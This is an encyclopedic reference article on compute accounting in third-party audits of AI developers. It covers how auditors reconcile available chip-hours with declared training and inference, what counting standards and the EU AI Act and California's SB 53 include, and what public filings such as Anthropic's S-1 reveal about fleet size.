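# Compute accounting in third-party audits of AI projects

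## What compute accounting is and how it became an audit idea

Compute accounting is a way of checking what an organisation reports about its AI work against the compute it had, meaning the processing power available to train or run AI systems. An outside auditor estimates how much the organisation could have computed over some period, subtracts its declared uses and the time its machines stood idle, and examines whatever is left. If a lot is left, the organisation may have run something it did not report. The method is of interest mainly for large AI projects, which occupy thousands of expensive chips for months, so omitting one would leave a large amount of compute unexplained.

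The audit idea appears briefly in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, April 2020), a report that collected ways for AI developers to back up claims about their own conduct with evidence. A passage on measuring compute gives the example of an auditor who notices that an organisation had more computing power available than it reportedly used on the project under audit, which might reveal unreported activities. The report does not develop the example into a procedure, and it attaches several caveats.

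The main obstacle to compute accounting was that nobody had a standard for measuring compute. Organisations used different kinds of hardware within one project, switched between more and less precise arithmetic, and built on previously trained models, so two honest reports could disagree. It was also unclear who should see the results, given companies' trade secrets and government laboratories' security concerns. Detailed accounting would cost money, and Brundage and colleagues could not say what would count as success. They therefore asked for a pilot in which one or more AI laboratories would account for a single project in as much detail as was feasible, but did not recommend comprehensive reporting for everyone. They wrote that compute accounting might become part of a wider audit but was "insufficient on its own".

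### Chips, operations and hours

AI developers do most of their computing on AI chips, processors designed to do simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference chip. The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

Manufacturers publish a peak speed for each chip, which depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. The *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates AI companies' computing power, lists the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the chip runs about half as fast. Large companies own or rent several types of chip, so analysts often convert a fleet into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides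 each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. By this method, one Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

A chip-hour is one AI chip available or in use for one hour. Auditors need to convert between chip-hours, which measure time, and FLOP, which measure work, because a developer may count its available chips in chip-hours but report its training in FLOP. The conversion depends on utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. This fraction is always below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

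FLOP utilisation is measured in two ways. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of peak speed that goes to operations the model needs, counting each once. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) is the share that goes to all operations, including repeated ones. Repeats are common in training because discarding an intermediate result and recomputing it later often saves memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP on chips that performed 1.5 × 10^25.

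*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts utilisation at anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the quality of the software. A chip rated at 10^15 FLOP per second performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour at its peak. At the utilisation rates in that range, it would perform between less than 3.6 × 10^16 and about 3.2 × 10^18 useful FLOP. A count of chips and hours is therefore not enough to determine how much computation took place.

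The chips do two broad kinds of work. Training creates or changes a model, and inference runs a finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to users' questions. A company that sells access to a model does a lot of both.

### From bookkeeping to reconciliation

The 2020 example compares an organisation's computing power with the needs of one project, but those two quantities will hardly ever match. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of the research and development share went to experiments and only a minority to final training runs. An auditor who looked at one final run would therefore find that it left out most of the company's compute, for legitimate reasons. The auditor can interpret that gap only with an account of everything else the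 compute was used for. The term "compute accounting" took some years to acquire this wider meaning.

Jackson and colleagues (2022), in an article published by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, used the example of financial accounting to argue for a common way of recording compute use. Companies follow Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, the American rules for financial statements, so investors can compare one firm with another. Compute had no equivalent. Many large companies had built internal tools to log each project's use, and cloud providers gave customers usage reports, but the formats differed between firms and sometimes between divisions of the same firm. The article called on standards bodies, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to convene the industry and agree on a common practice. Its reasons included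 budgeting, carbon emissions, monitoring risky large models, and auditing, which consistent records would make possible.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used the term for an outsider's estimate rather than a company's own records. A cloud provider, which rents chips to AI developers, would estimate how much compute a customer had consumed on a given cluster (a group of linked chips). Multiplying the cluster's speed by the length of the rental gives what Heim and colleagues call a "compute budget", which the customer may use for one big training run, several small ones or inference. Even if the provider doesn't know which of these took place, no single job can have exceeded the total, so the estimate is useful as an upper bound. Identifying the type of job is a separate task, which they call workload classification.

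An estimate in the same paper shows that the missing standard still caused practical problems. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the US executive order on AI then in force, would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. This implies a peak speed of about 6.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, which is about a third of the 8-bit figure from Epoch AI and well below the 16-bit figure. The difference hardly matters for a rough sense of scale, but it is too large for an auditor trying to make compute accounts balance.

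This reference uses "compute accounting" in the sense introduced by Baker and colleagues (2025), who asked how states could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. It involves verifying how much AI compute a party used, then verifying that declared uses explain a high fraction of it. They acknowledge in a footnote that this differs from earlier work, which aimed for a single estimate of consumption rather than a comparison of the sources of compute with its uses.

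The comparison can support a negative claim, which no single estimate can do unless the total is very small. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of a developer that wants to prove it has not trained any model above some FLOP threshold. The developer would show what each of its jobs was and that together they add up to the full capacity of its data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* applies a slightly looser test, which allows some compute to be unaccounted for as long as it is too little for a violation. The looser test seems more realistic, given how uncertain utilisation is.

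The term still has no settled meaning. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes "compute provisioning audits", which would total the FLOP that a cloud provider supplies to each customer. This is close to the 2024 meaning of "compute accounting". *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses "compute accounting" for a registry of who owns which chips. Such a registry would help in drawing up the inventory, but it would not record what the chips did.

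### The balance

In the sense of Baker and colleagues, the whole method rests on one identity:

available compute = declared compute + idle compute + unexplained remainder

Available compute is all the chip-hours that the organisation could have used in the audit period, on chips it owned or rented. Declared compute is the part it reports and assigns to named uses. Idle compute is the chip-hours in which available chips were off, broken, held spare or not yet in service. The unexplained remainder is available compute minus declared and idle compute. If the organisation reports declared compute in FLOP, the auditor has to convert it into chip-hours before subtracting it.

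As an illustration, take an invented developer with 100,000 identical chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and an audit period of 90 days. Its nominal available compute is

100,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 216 million chip-hours.

If every chip had run at its peak throughout, the developer would have performed about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. This is an upper bound, since no real fleet runs near its peak for three months. The 216 million chip-hours are also "nominal", because a real inventory changes from week to week as chips arrive, fail or go back to the company that rented them out.

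The invented developer's fleet is modest by current standards. If its chips' peak performance is stated for 8-bit numbers, the fleet equals about 50,500 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The world total reached around 20 million by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

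The remainder is whatever the other terms fail to cover, so every mistake in them affects it. A miscounted rack of chips, a job logged twice and a secret training run all change the same number. The remainder is negative if the developer declares more than it could have run, in which case either the declaration is too high or the inventory is incomplete. One per cent of 216 million chip-hours is 2.16 million, or a thousand chips running day and night for the full 90 days. Baker and colleagues want to be able to detect large-scale use, which they define as what thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months, and an accounting error of a few per cent is already of that order.

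### Why compute and not something else

Besides compute, an AI project needs data, algorithms, skilled people, electricity and often water, and an auditor could in principle try to account for any of these. Baker and colleagues compare the resources by how specific they are to large-scale AI and how much physical space they take up. An auditor can track a specialised resource without prying into unrelated activities, and a bulky one is hard to hide. Their ratings are as follows.

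| Resource | Specialised to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (high-end AI chips) | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Water | No | Varies |

Algorithms are as specialised to AI as chips are, but a company can copy them onto a memory stick. Data can be copied just as easily, and small projects often use text collections similar to those of large ones. People are harder to copy, but they divide their time between tasks, and auditing who was thinking about what would be intrusive and unreliable. Water use depends on the cooling system. Some data centres evaporate a lot of water, while others use electric chillers and need none for cooling.

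Electricity use is the closest alternative to compute as a measure for audits. A big data centre draws an unusual amount of power in one place and often has its own substation, but many other things draw power too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study has measured how often they would cause false alarms.

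The ratings are judgements, and Baker and colleagues offer no measurements to support them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, reaches the same preference by different reasoning, emphasising that compute is quantifiable and that only a small number of companies have much of it. Accounting for compute is still difficult. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the verification of compute workloads among the field's unsolved problems, and AI chips also run other software, so even the most specialised resource in the table leaves some non-AI work to account for.

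### Are the declarations true, and are they complete?

Baker and colleagues borrowed their basic division from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. Its inspectors check that a state's declarations are both "correct" and "complete". For AI, this means checking whether the declared uses of compute are true and whether there are undeclared ones.

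The balance depends on both answers. Suppose the invented developer wants to hide a training run. If it ran the job on its known chips and left it out of the declaration, the chip-hours would appear in the remainder. If it instead overstated the chip-hours of a legitimate project and used the surplus for the secret run, the books would balance, and only a check on the declared project would reveal the lie. The books would also balance if it used a data centre the auditor doesn't know about, because those chips would be missing from both available and declared compute.

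In the strict sense, compute accounting detects undeclared use of known chips, which is the role Baker and colleagues give it in their scheme. Verifying that declared work took place as described and searching for hidden chips are separate tasks. Baker and colleagues add another, which is to check that truthfully declared work follows the applicable rules, because a developer could openly report a forbidden project.

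Later papers use the same division but don't always draw the boundary in the same place. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) keeps the scheme and the names "Prover" and "Verifier", which correspond to developer and auditor here. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) defines completeness as accounting for every chip capable of training a model, and correctness as the identified chips doing what their owner declared. A secret job on a known chip is therefore a correctness failure in that paper, whereas Baker and colleagues treat it as a completeness failure.

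A developer with something to hide will pick the route on which it is least likely to be caught, so the audit is only about as strong as its weakest check. The developer might also put half of a forbidden project in a hidden data centre and half in the unexplained compute of a known one, with each half small enough to escape notice. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing a margin for this, for example by setting the threshold for each check at half the size of the violation the audit is supposed to catch.

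## Measuring how much compute the organisation had

The auditor starts with available compute, because every later step subtracts from it. The auditor works from an inventory that lists each batch of AI chips the developer could have used, with its type, number of chips, location and owner, and the first and last hours it was available during the audit period. Multiplying the number of chips in each batch by the hours they were available, then adding the results, gives available compute in chip-hours.

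### The period and the boundary

The audit period needs exact start and end times, since the invented developer's 100,000 chips run for 2.4 million chip-hours a day. Each period should also begin when the last one ended, or the developer could run undeclared work in between. Opinions differ on how long the period should be. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish a breakdown of their compute use about every two weeks. A 90-day period, as in the example here, covers more of a long training run, but the fleet will also change more during it.

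Deciding whose chips count is harder. A chip counts if the organisation could have used it, so control matters more than legal title. That suggests the following rules.

| Source of compute | Treatment | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Owned chips | Include, minus those rented out to others | Owner and tenant both count the same chips, or neither does |
| Leased chips and data centres | Include from the day of handover | The signature may come years before the handover |
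| Cloud rentals | Include all reserved time and all billed on-demand time | Accounts with small providers or in another company's name |
| Parent company and affiliates | Include what the developer can direct to its own work | Chips move between the AI laboratory and the rest of the group |
| Partners that host the developer's models | Include only if the developer can put the chips to other uses, otherwise list separately | Partners and developers account for these chips differently |
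| Model access bought from other companies | Leave out of chip-hours, but record the purchases | Another company's model may do part of the project's work |

Counting affiliates can change the total more than anything else in the table. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 3.4 million were in operation. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had access to roughly 1.6 million, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 2.6 million. The rest served Google's cloud customers and products such as advertising. An audit of DeepMind alone would therefore cover about a third of the chips its parent owns, and would depend on Google's internal records to show that no others had been lent to it. An audit of all of Google would count any lent chips, but would also cover much work unrelated to frontier AI. In their proposal for cloud providers, Heim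 and colleagues argue that an AI company should not escape the rules by classing its usage as internal.

It is also unclear whether chips that partners use to host a developer's models should count as the developer's compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and run those models on their own chips. Anthropic pays for this computing and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked a fifth of the revenue from the Microsoft-hosted products and did not pay for the chips. Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting, and thinks this choice may shift its estimates by 10 to 25%. It also notes that the developer may be unable to move these chips to research. For an audit, whether the developer can redirect the chips is a better test than who pays for them, because chips it cannot redirect are of little use for a hidden project.

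A developer that buys access to another company's model cannot report chip-hours for it, because the developer pays by the token (a word or part of a word) and does not know how many chips produced the text. The purchases still belong in the file, because the developer could use the model to write training data or code. Dean and Larsen list external compute among the loopholes that worry them most, partly because a company could exploit it without telling an outright lie. They recommend that each disclosure state explicitly that the company is not exploiting this loophole.

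### Records for each line

No single document establishes that a given chip was available at a given time, so the auditor has to combine several. An asset register lists what the developer owns, usually by serial number, but the developer writes it, so the auditor compares it with delivery notes and the manufacturer's invoices, which come from the seller. For rented chips, the equivalents are the lease and the provider's bills. Commissioning records, made when engineers test a new rack and release it for use, show when the chips became available. Electricity meter readings provide a physical check on all of these records.

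Cloud bills are particularly good evidence. Providers already record which hardware a customer requested and for how many hours, and Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find these data very difficult or impossible to alter. Providers bill on-demand machines by periods ranging from seconds to hours, and reserved machines by periods ranging from days to months. Reserved time counts in full even if the machines sat idle, because the customer could have used them. Bills are weaker evidence of who the customer is, since a developer could rent through a subsidiary or a front company. Heim and colleagues point to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which includes finding out who ultimately owns or controls them.

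The cross-checks compare records that different people made for different reasons. If the manufacturer invoiced 20,000 chips and the register lists 18,000, the other 2,000 may be in a warehouse, with an affiliate, or at a site the auditor has not seen. If the register lists more chips than the invoices, the developer may have bought some second-hand or counted rented ones as its own. Serial numbers help the auditor check whether any chip has been listed twice.

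Electricity use gives only a rough estimate of how many chips a site has. Epoch AI's figure is about 1,450 watts per installed H100, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so 100,000 of them would draw up to 145 megawatts. A meter at the site entrance also measures cooling and other losses, which can bring the total to between 1.1 and 1.7 times what the computing equipment draws. A reading of 247 megawatts would therefore fit 100,000 chips in an inefficient building or about 154,000 in an efficient one. The auditor can narrow this range with meters on the computing equipment, but the reading still gives only a minimum number of chips, because some may have been switched off.

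NVIDIA's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) describes a software inventory tool, created by Google, that records each AI workload it recognises on a cluster. The tool covers only supported types of workload, and operators choose which parts of the cluster report to it. It cannot replace a count of chips, because its output omits any chip that is idle or running something the tool doesn't recognise.

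### When does a chip become available?

Before anyone uses a chip, it may pass through several owners and buildings, wait in storage, or sit in a rack without power. Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts operating between half a quarter and two quarters after the manufacturer records its sale, but acknowledges that detailed evidence is lacking. The cloud provider CoreWeave once said that installation took it about three months, and had cut this to weeks by late 2025. Early that year, overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 chips for months after delivery. An auditor who counted those chips from their delivery date would have greatly overstated how much compute their owners had.

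As an illustration, suppose 20,000 of the invented developer's 100,000 chips enter service 30 days into the 90-day period. The nominal figure of 216 million chip-hours then needs a correction:

20,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days = 14.4 million chip-hours

216 million − 14.4 million = 201.6 million chip-hours

The correction is 6.7% of the nominal total, equivalent to about 6,700 chips running for the whole period, so the accuracy of the start date matters. A developer could hide compute by using the chips for a month and then recording them as new. Power readings and network traffic from the racks during those 30 days would show whether the chips were out of service.

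An auditor could also make this correction twice. Dean and Larsen count new racks that have not started work as idle compute, whereas the calculation above subtracts them from available compute. The accounts balance under either treatment if the auditor applies it consistently. But if the auditor subtracts the 14.4 million chip-hours from available compute and also counts them as idle, the developer could hide the same amount of undeclared work. In this report, available compute excludes chips that the developer could not yet use, and idle compute includes only racks that were ready for use but had not been put to work.

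### The compute budget

Heim and colleagues define a compute budget as capacity multiplied by time, which works for both owned and rented chips. In the illustration, the 201.6 million chip-hours limit any single workload to about 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The bound is most informative for small fleets and rules out very little for the full fleet. In the illustration, reaching 10^26 FLOP at full speed takes about 27.8 million chip-hours, or about 12,900 chips running for 90 days. A customer with fewer of these chips could not have completed a run of that size in those 90 days.

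To give an upper bound, the calculation must use the chip's full peak speed for the fastest number format the job could have used. Heim and colleagues describe a version that multiplies peak speed by an assumed average utilisation. This gives a more realistic estimate, but it is no longer an upper bound, because the developer's engineers may achieve higher utilisation than assumed. An auditor who used the H100's 16-bit speed for a job that ran in 8-bit would set the bound at about half its correct value.

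The bound also covers only the capacity included in it. If the developer rents 10,000 of these chips from each of three providers for 90 days, none of the three clusters could reach 10^26 FLOP alone, but together they could exceed 2 × 10^26. A developer might also train a model partly at one provider and then continue at another. For this reason, Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate the speed available to each customer as well as the total computation. An auditor with a complete inventory can add up the three budgets. Information about how the machines are connected then helps the auditor decide whether they could have worked on the same job at the same time.

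Providers can replace the theoretical budget with measurements, such as counts of the operations each chip performed or the data moving through its memory. These are closer to actual use, though some need privileged access to the machines. The auditor needs figures for both measured use and available compute, because a chip that sat idle all week has a measured use near zero but was available for 168 chip-hours.

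### Adding up different chips

The invented developer has only one type of chip, but Anthropic's fleet includes Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so a single total has to be in H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's 8-bit conversion, a GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s and a Trainium2 as about 0.66. The roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips at one Amazon campus in Indiana therefore count as about 470,000 H100s.

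These ratios are correct for peak 8-bit arithmetic and only approximate for anything else. Unlike the H100, the GB200 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, at about twice its 8-bit speed. On a job that tolerates 4-bit precision, a GB200 does the work of about five H100s.

H100-equivalents based on arithmetic speed also leave out differences in memory. Epoch AI gives the H100 and the later H200 the same value of 1.00 because their arithmetic is equally fast. But the H200 has about three-quarters more memory and moves data in and out of it faster, so it can serve many large models more quickly. A fleet of H200s would therefore produce more output than the same number of H100s, and an auditor who used the volume of text served to infer the number of chips would get that number wrong.

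A conversion ratio also leaves out networking. Ten thousand chips on a fast network can train one large model together, but if they were scattered over fifty sites, they would spend much of their time idle, waiting for data from one another. The former US executive order on AI required companies to report a cluster only if it had both a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 100 gigabits per second.

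The practical approach is to record chip-hours separately for each type of chip, along with memory and network, and to convert them to a common unit only when a single total is needed. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies publish the conversion ratios they use, but it is even more important that the inventory and the declared work use the same ratios. If the auditor counts a GB200 as 2.53 H100s and the developer counts it as 2.3, about 9% of the time on those chips will be unaccounted for, even though the developer has hidden nothing.

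### What outsiders can infer

Someone without access to a developer's records can still test whether its declared capacity is plausible. Companies that sell shares in the United States publish audited accounts and describe their main contracts, and researchers combine these with chip sales to estimate who has how much compute. Anthropic became a good test case on 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its first public sale of shares. The form carries the usual warning that its information is incomplete and may change. Anthropic had filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026) by 17 November, so anyone using the figures should record which version they come from.

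Capital spending is nearly useless for measuring Anthropic's compute, because the company rents almost all its chips and they appear on other companies' balance sheets. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports from the filing that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, which would be far too little to buy a large fleet of chips. By comparison, Epoch AI puts the 2024 capital spending on Colossus, a data centre of the rocket and AI company SpaceX, at $6 billion.

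Its spending on compute is more revealing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, or about $2 million an hour. Dividing that hourly figure by the hourly price of renting a chip gives the average number of chips, but the right price is uncertain. Epoch AI cites an August 2025 survey in which long-term contracts cost between $1.30 and $1.60 an hour per H100-equivalent.

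SpaceX, one of Anthropic's suppliers, has disclosed enough to work out another price. According to its S-1, as quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity in Colossus and its successor, Colossus II. The newsletter robonomics, in *SpaceX*, quotes a revised version of the filing that puts the capacity at approximately 325,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI counts over 220,000 chips in the first Colossus, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. If the others are GB200s, the total is about 545,000 H100-equivalents at roughly $3.10 an hour each, including storage and networking, which is about twice the survey price.

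Anthropic's bill would have paid for an average of almost 1.6 million H100-equivalents in the first half of 2026 at $1.30 an hour, or about 660,000 at $3.10. The true figure could lie outside this range if the bill includes large costs other than renting chips. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 is between these figures, at 1.19 million with a 90% interval from 840,000 to 1.72 million. It rests mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity. Epoch AI treats the memo as possibly biased and widens the interval accordingly. The estimate also depends on the mix of chips, because Trainium2 chips do less arithmetic per watt. Raising their assumed share of Anthropic's power from 20% to 80% lowers the central estimate by about 15%.

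An average can also go out of date quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports, citing an amended filing, that short-term compute alone cost Anthropic $5 billion in the third quarter. An auditor who used the first-half average for September would probably have missed a large part of Anthropic's compute.

Epoch AI could estimate OpenAI's compute in two ways. Its figure of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 comes from power data, and a calculation from cloud spending gives 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the same two methods give 384,000 and 506,000, a difference of about a third, so the close match in 2025 may be partly luck.

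Ownership estimates need more steps to produce a figure for one developer. Epoch AI starts with chip sales, assigns the chips to owners using company disclosures and analysts' estimates, allows for installation time, and then estimates what share of the parent company's fleet the AI laboratory uses. Epoch AI says it attributes ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria", which suits research on the industry but not defining an audit boundary. Renting also separates ownership from use. SpaceX owned about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, but only around 1.1 million remained for its own AI laboratory after Anthropic took over the first Colossus, and fewer if Anthropic was also using part of the second.

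Public evidence can therefore expose a gross misstatement. For example, it would have cast doubt on a declaration by Anthropic of 300,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. But if Anthropic had declared 1 million and actually had 1.3 million, both figures would have fallen well within Epoch AI's interval, and nobody outside the company could have identified the missing 300,000.

### Contracts for future capacity

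The largest figures in these filings are for compute that nobody has used yet. Global Data Center Hub reports that by 30 June 2026 Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Forlini (2026) reports planned compute spending of up to $567 billion, based on the first version of the S-1, and Rijo reports total compute commitments of $895.4 billion, based on the amended version. These totals evidently cover different sets of contracts, and none of them measures the number of chips in service. Dividing any of them by a rental price would give an estimate many times larger than the fleet Anthropic had.

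Future capacity is also uncertain. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Anthropic secured "up to" 5 gigawatts when it committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon. That figure is a maximum and doesn't show when the capacity will be delivered. Either party can end the SpaceX agreements with 90 days' notice. Even after a contract begins, the chips may arrive slowly. Meta signed a $14.2 billion deal with CoreWeave, worth about $2.3 billion a year, but Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's accounts that Meta was spending at most $800 million a year under it in early 2026.

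The SpaceX deal shows how large the resulting error can be. An auditor examining April to June 2026 who entered all 325,000 chips for the full 91 days would record 710 million chip-hours. The parties signed in May, so the chips were available for at most 61 days, which gives 476 million chip-hours. The true figure was lower still because SpaceX handed over the capacity gradually during May and June. The auditor would therefore overcount by at least 234 million chip-hours, more than the invented developer's entire fleet provides in 90 days.

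Contracts are still worth collecting because auditors can check their start dates against the inventory. A lease that began during the audit period should have a matching row, with a handover date and a first invoice. If the row is missing, the auditor should ask where the chips are. Finding sites that appear in no contract requires other evidence, such as satellite images.

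## Checking the compute reported for the audited project

Once the auditor knows how much compute the developer had, the auditor checks the figure the developer reports for the audited project, usually the development of one AI model. The auditor has to find out which work the figure covers before checking the arithmetic. Two teams can agree on every measurement and still report totals that differ by a factor of two if one leaves out work that the other includes.

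### What belongs to the project

Developing a large language model takes many separate jobs. The largest is usually the final pre-training run, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Before that run, engineers do smaller experiments to choose the settings, and some of their large runs fail or produce nothing useful. Afterwards they fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, selected set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some of the training text may be synthetic data, which another model generated. In distillation, a new "student" model is trained on the outputs of a finished "teacher" model.

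Published figures often leave most of this out. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (2025), a law journal article, estimates of training compute typically cover only the final pre-training run. The low training cost that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published for its V3 model likewise excluded earlier research and experiments.

The convention mattered less when the EU was drafting its AI Act, because pre-training then made up 90 to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Since then, developers have relied much more on distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, estimates that about 20% of the training compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went to post-training.

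A compute audit needs the widest scope. It should count every job that occupied the developer's chips for the project, including failed ones, because a run that crashed after a week used as many chip-hours as a successful week-long run on the same number of chips. If a job serves several projects, such as an experiment whose results shape three later models, the developer can put it in a shared research category, as long as it appears only once. If the developer trained a teacher model before the audit period, that training adds nothing to the period's chip-hours, but the auditor should still record the model because it explains how a student model trained with little compute could be so capable.

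Legal thresholds use a different kind of total. Legislators treat training compute as a rough sign of a model's capability, so they count the compute used to produce each model, and the same compute can count towards several models. Suppose a developer spends 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP on a base model and fine-tunes it into two products. Each product's legal total includes the base model's compute, so the two totals add up to at least 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, although the base model was trained only once. An auditor who added up the legal totals would count that training run twice, so a hidden run could go undetected. It is safer to ask for a list of jobs, with the chip-hours and FLOP for each, and to mark which jobs count towards which legal total.

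### What should a counting standard include?

In its 2024 *Issue Brief*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, recommends counting every numerical operation equally, whatever its precision. It advises developers to leave out recomputed operations, because these do not make the model more capable, and to leave out discarded versions and branches of the model. It accepts approximations if together they change the total by less than 5%.

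The Forum also recommends that when developers combine separately trained models and then train the combination, they count all the compute toward one model. If the parts never train together, as with a chatbot and a separate safety filter, developers should count each part's compute separately. When several variants of one base model exceed a threshold, the developer should have to report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months.

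*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) disputes parts of this guidance. Its principles aim to leave developers few opportunities to game the rules, avoid discouraging work that reduces risk, and let different companies and jurisdictions apply the rules consistently.

The exclusion of discarded branches is the Forum's weakest rule by the first of those aims. The Forum excludes them because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. But a team that trains ten branches and keeps the best has used all ten to find it, and the model is probably better as a result. The exclusion also gives developers a reason to describe as much work as possible as discarded. The best argument for the rule is that an experiment may inform many later models, and there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them. A compute audit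 avoids this problem because the auditor only has to assign the experiment to one category.

The second aim is a reason to leave safety tests out of legal totals, because a developer close to a threshold could otherwise stay below it by testing less. Erben and colleagues propose counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to changing the parameters of a deployed model (the numbers that training adjusts), and allowing exclusions only under clear criteria. This default would suit both aims fairly well.

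### What the EU and California count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider then has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and take steps to reduce its risks. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the total includes, as a general rule, all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

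The total includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not public, even data the developer threw away. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and has to count the compute for all 100 because it needed them all to choose the 10. The same reasoning would apply to discarded branches of a model, but the guidelines exclude research that improves a model only through lessons people learn from it. They also exclude the compute used to train teacher models, which Casper and colleagues had credited an earlier draft with counting.

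California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training uses more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. The definition is much shorter than the EU guidelines and does not address several types of work.

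| Work | EU guidelines, towards 10^25 | SB 53, towards 10^26 | Compute audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including discarded data | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is public | No | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Training a teacher model | No | Not mentioned | Yes, once, if it took place in the period |
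| Training a model that scores answers | No | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Recomputing results to save memory | No | Not mentioned | Yes, as part of the job's chip-hours |

Providers may use any estimation method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, but they must document their assumptions. Near the threshold, this margin can determine whether the model falls under the stricter rules. For example, a provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25.

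The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

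An official standard for the measurements may take longer. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that the EU amended the Act in 2026 but that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

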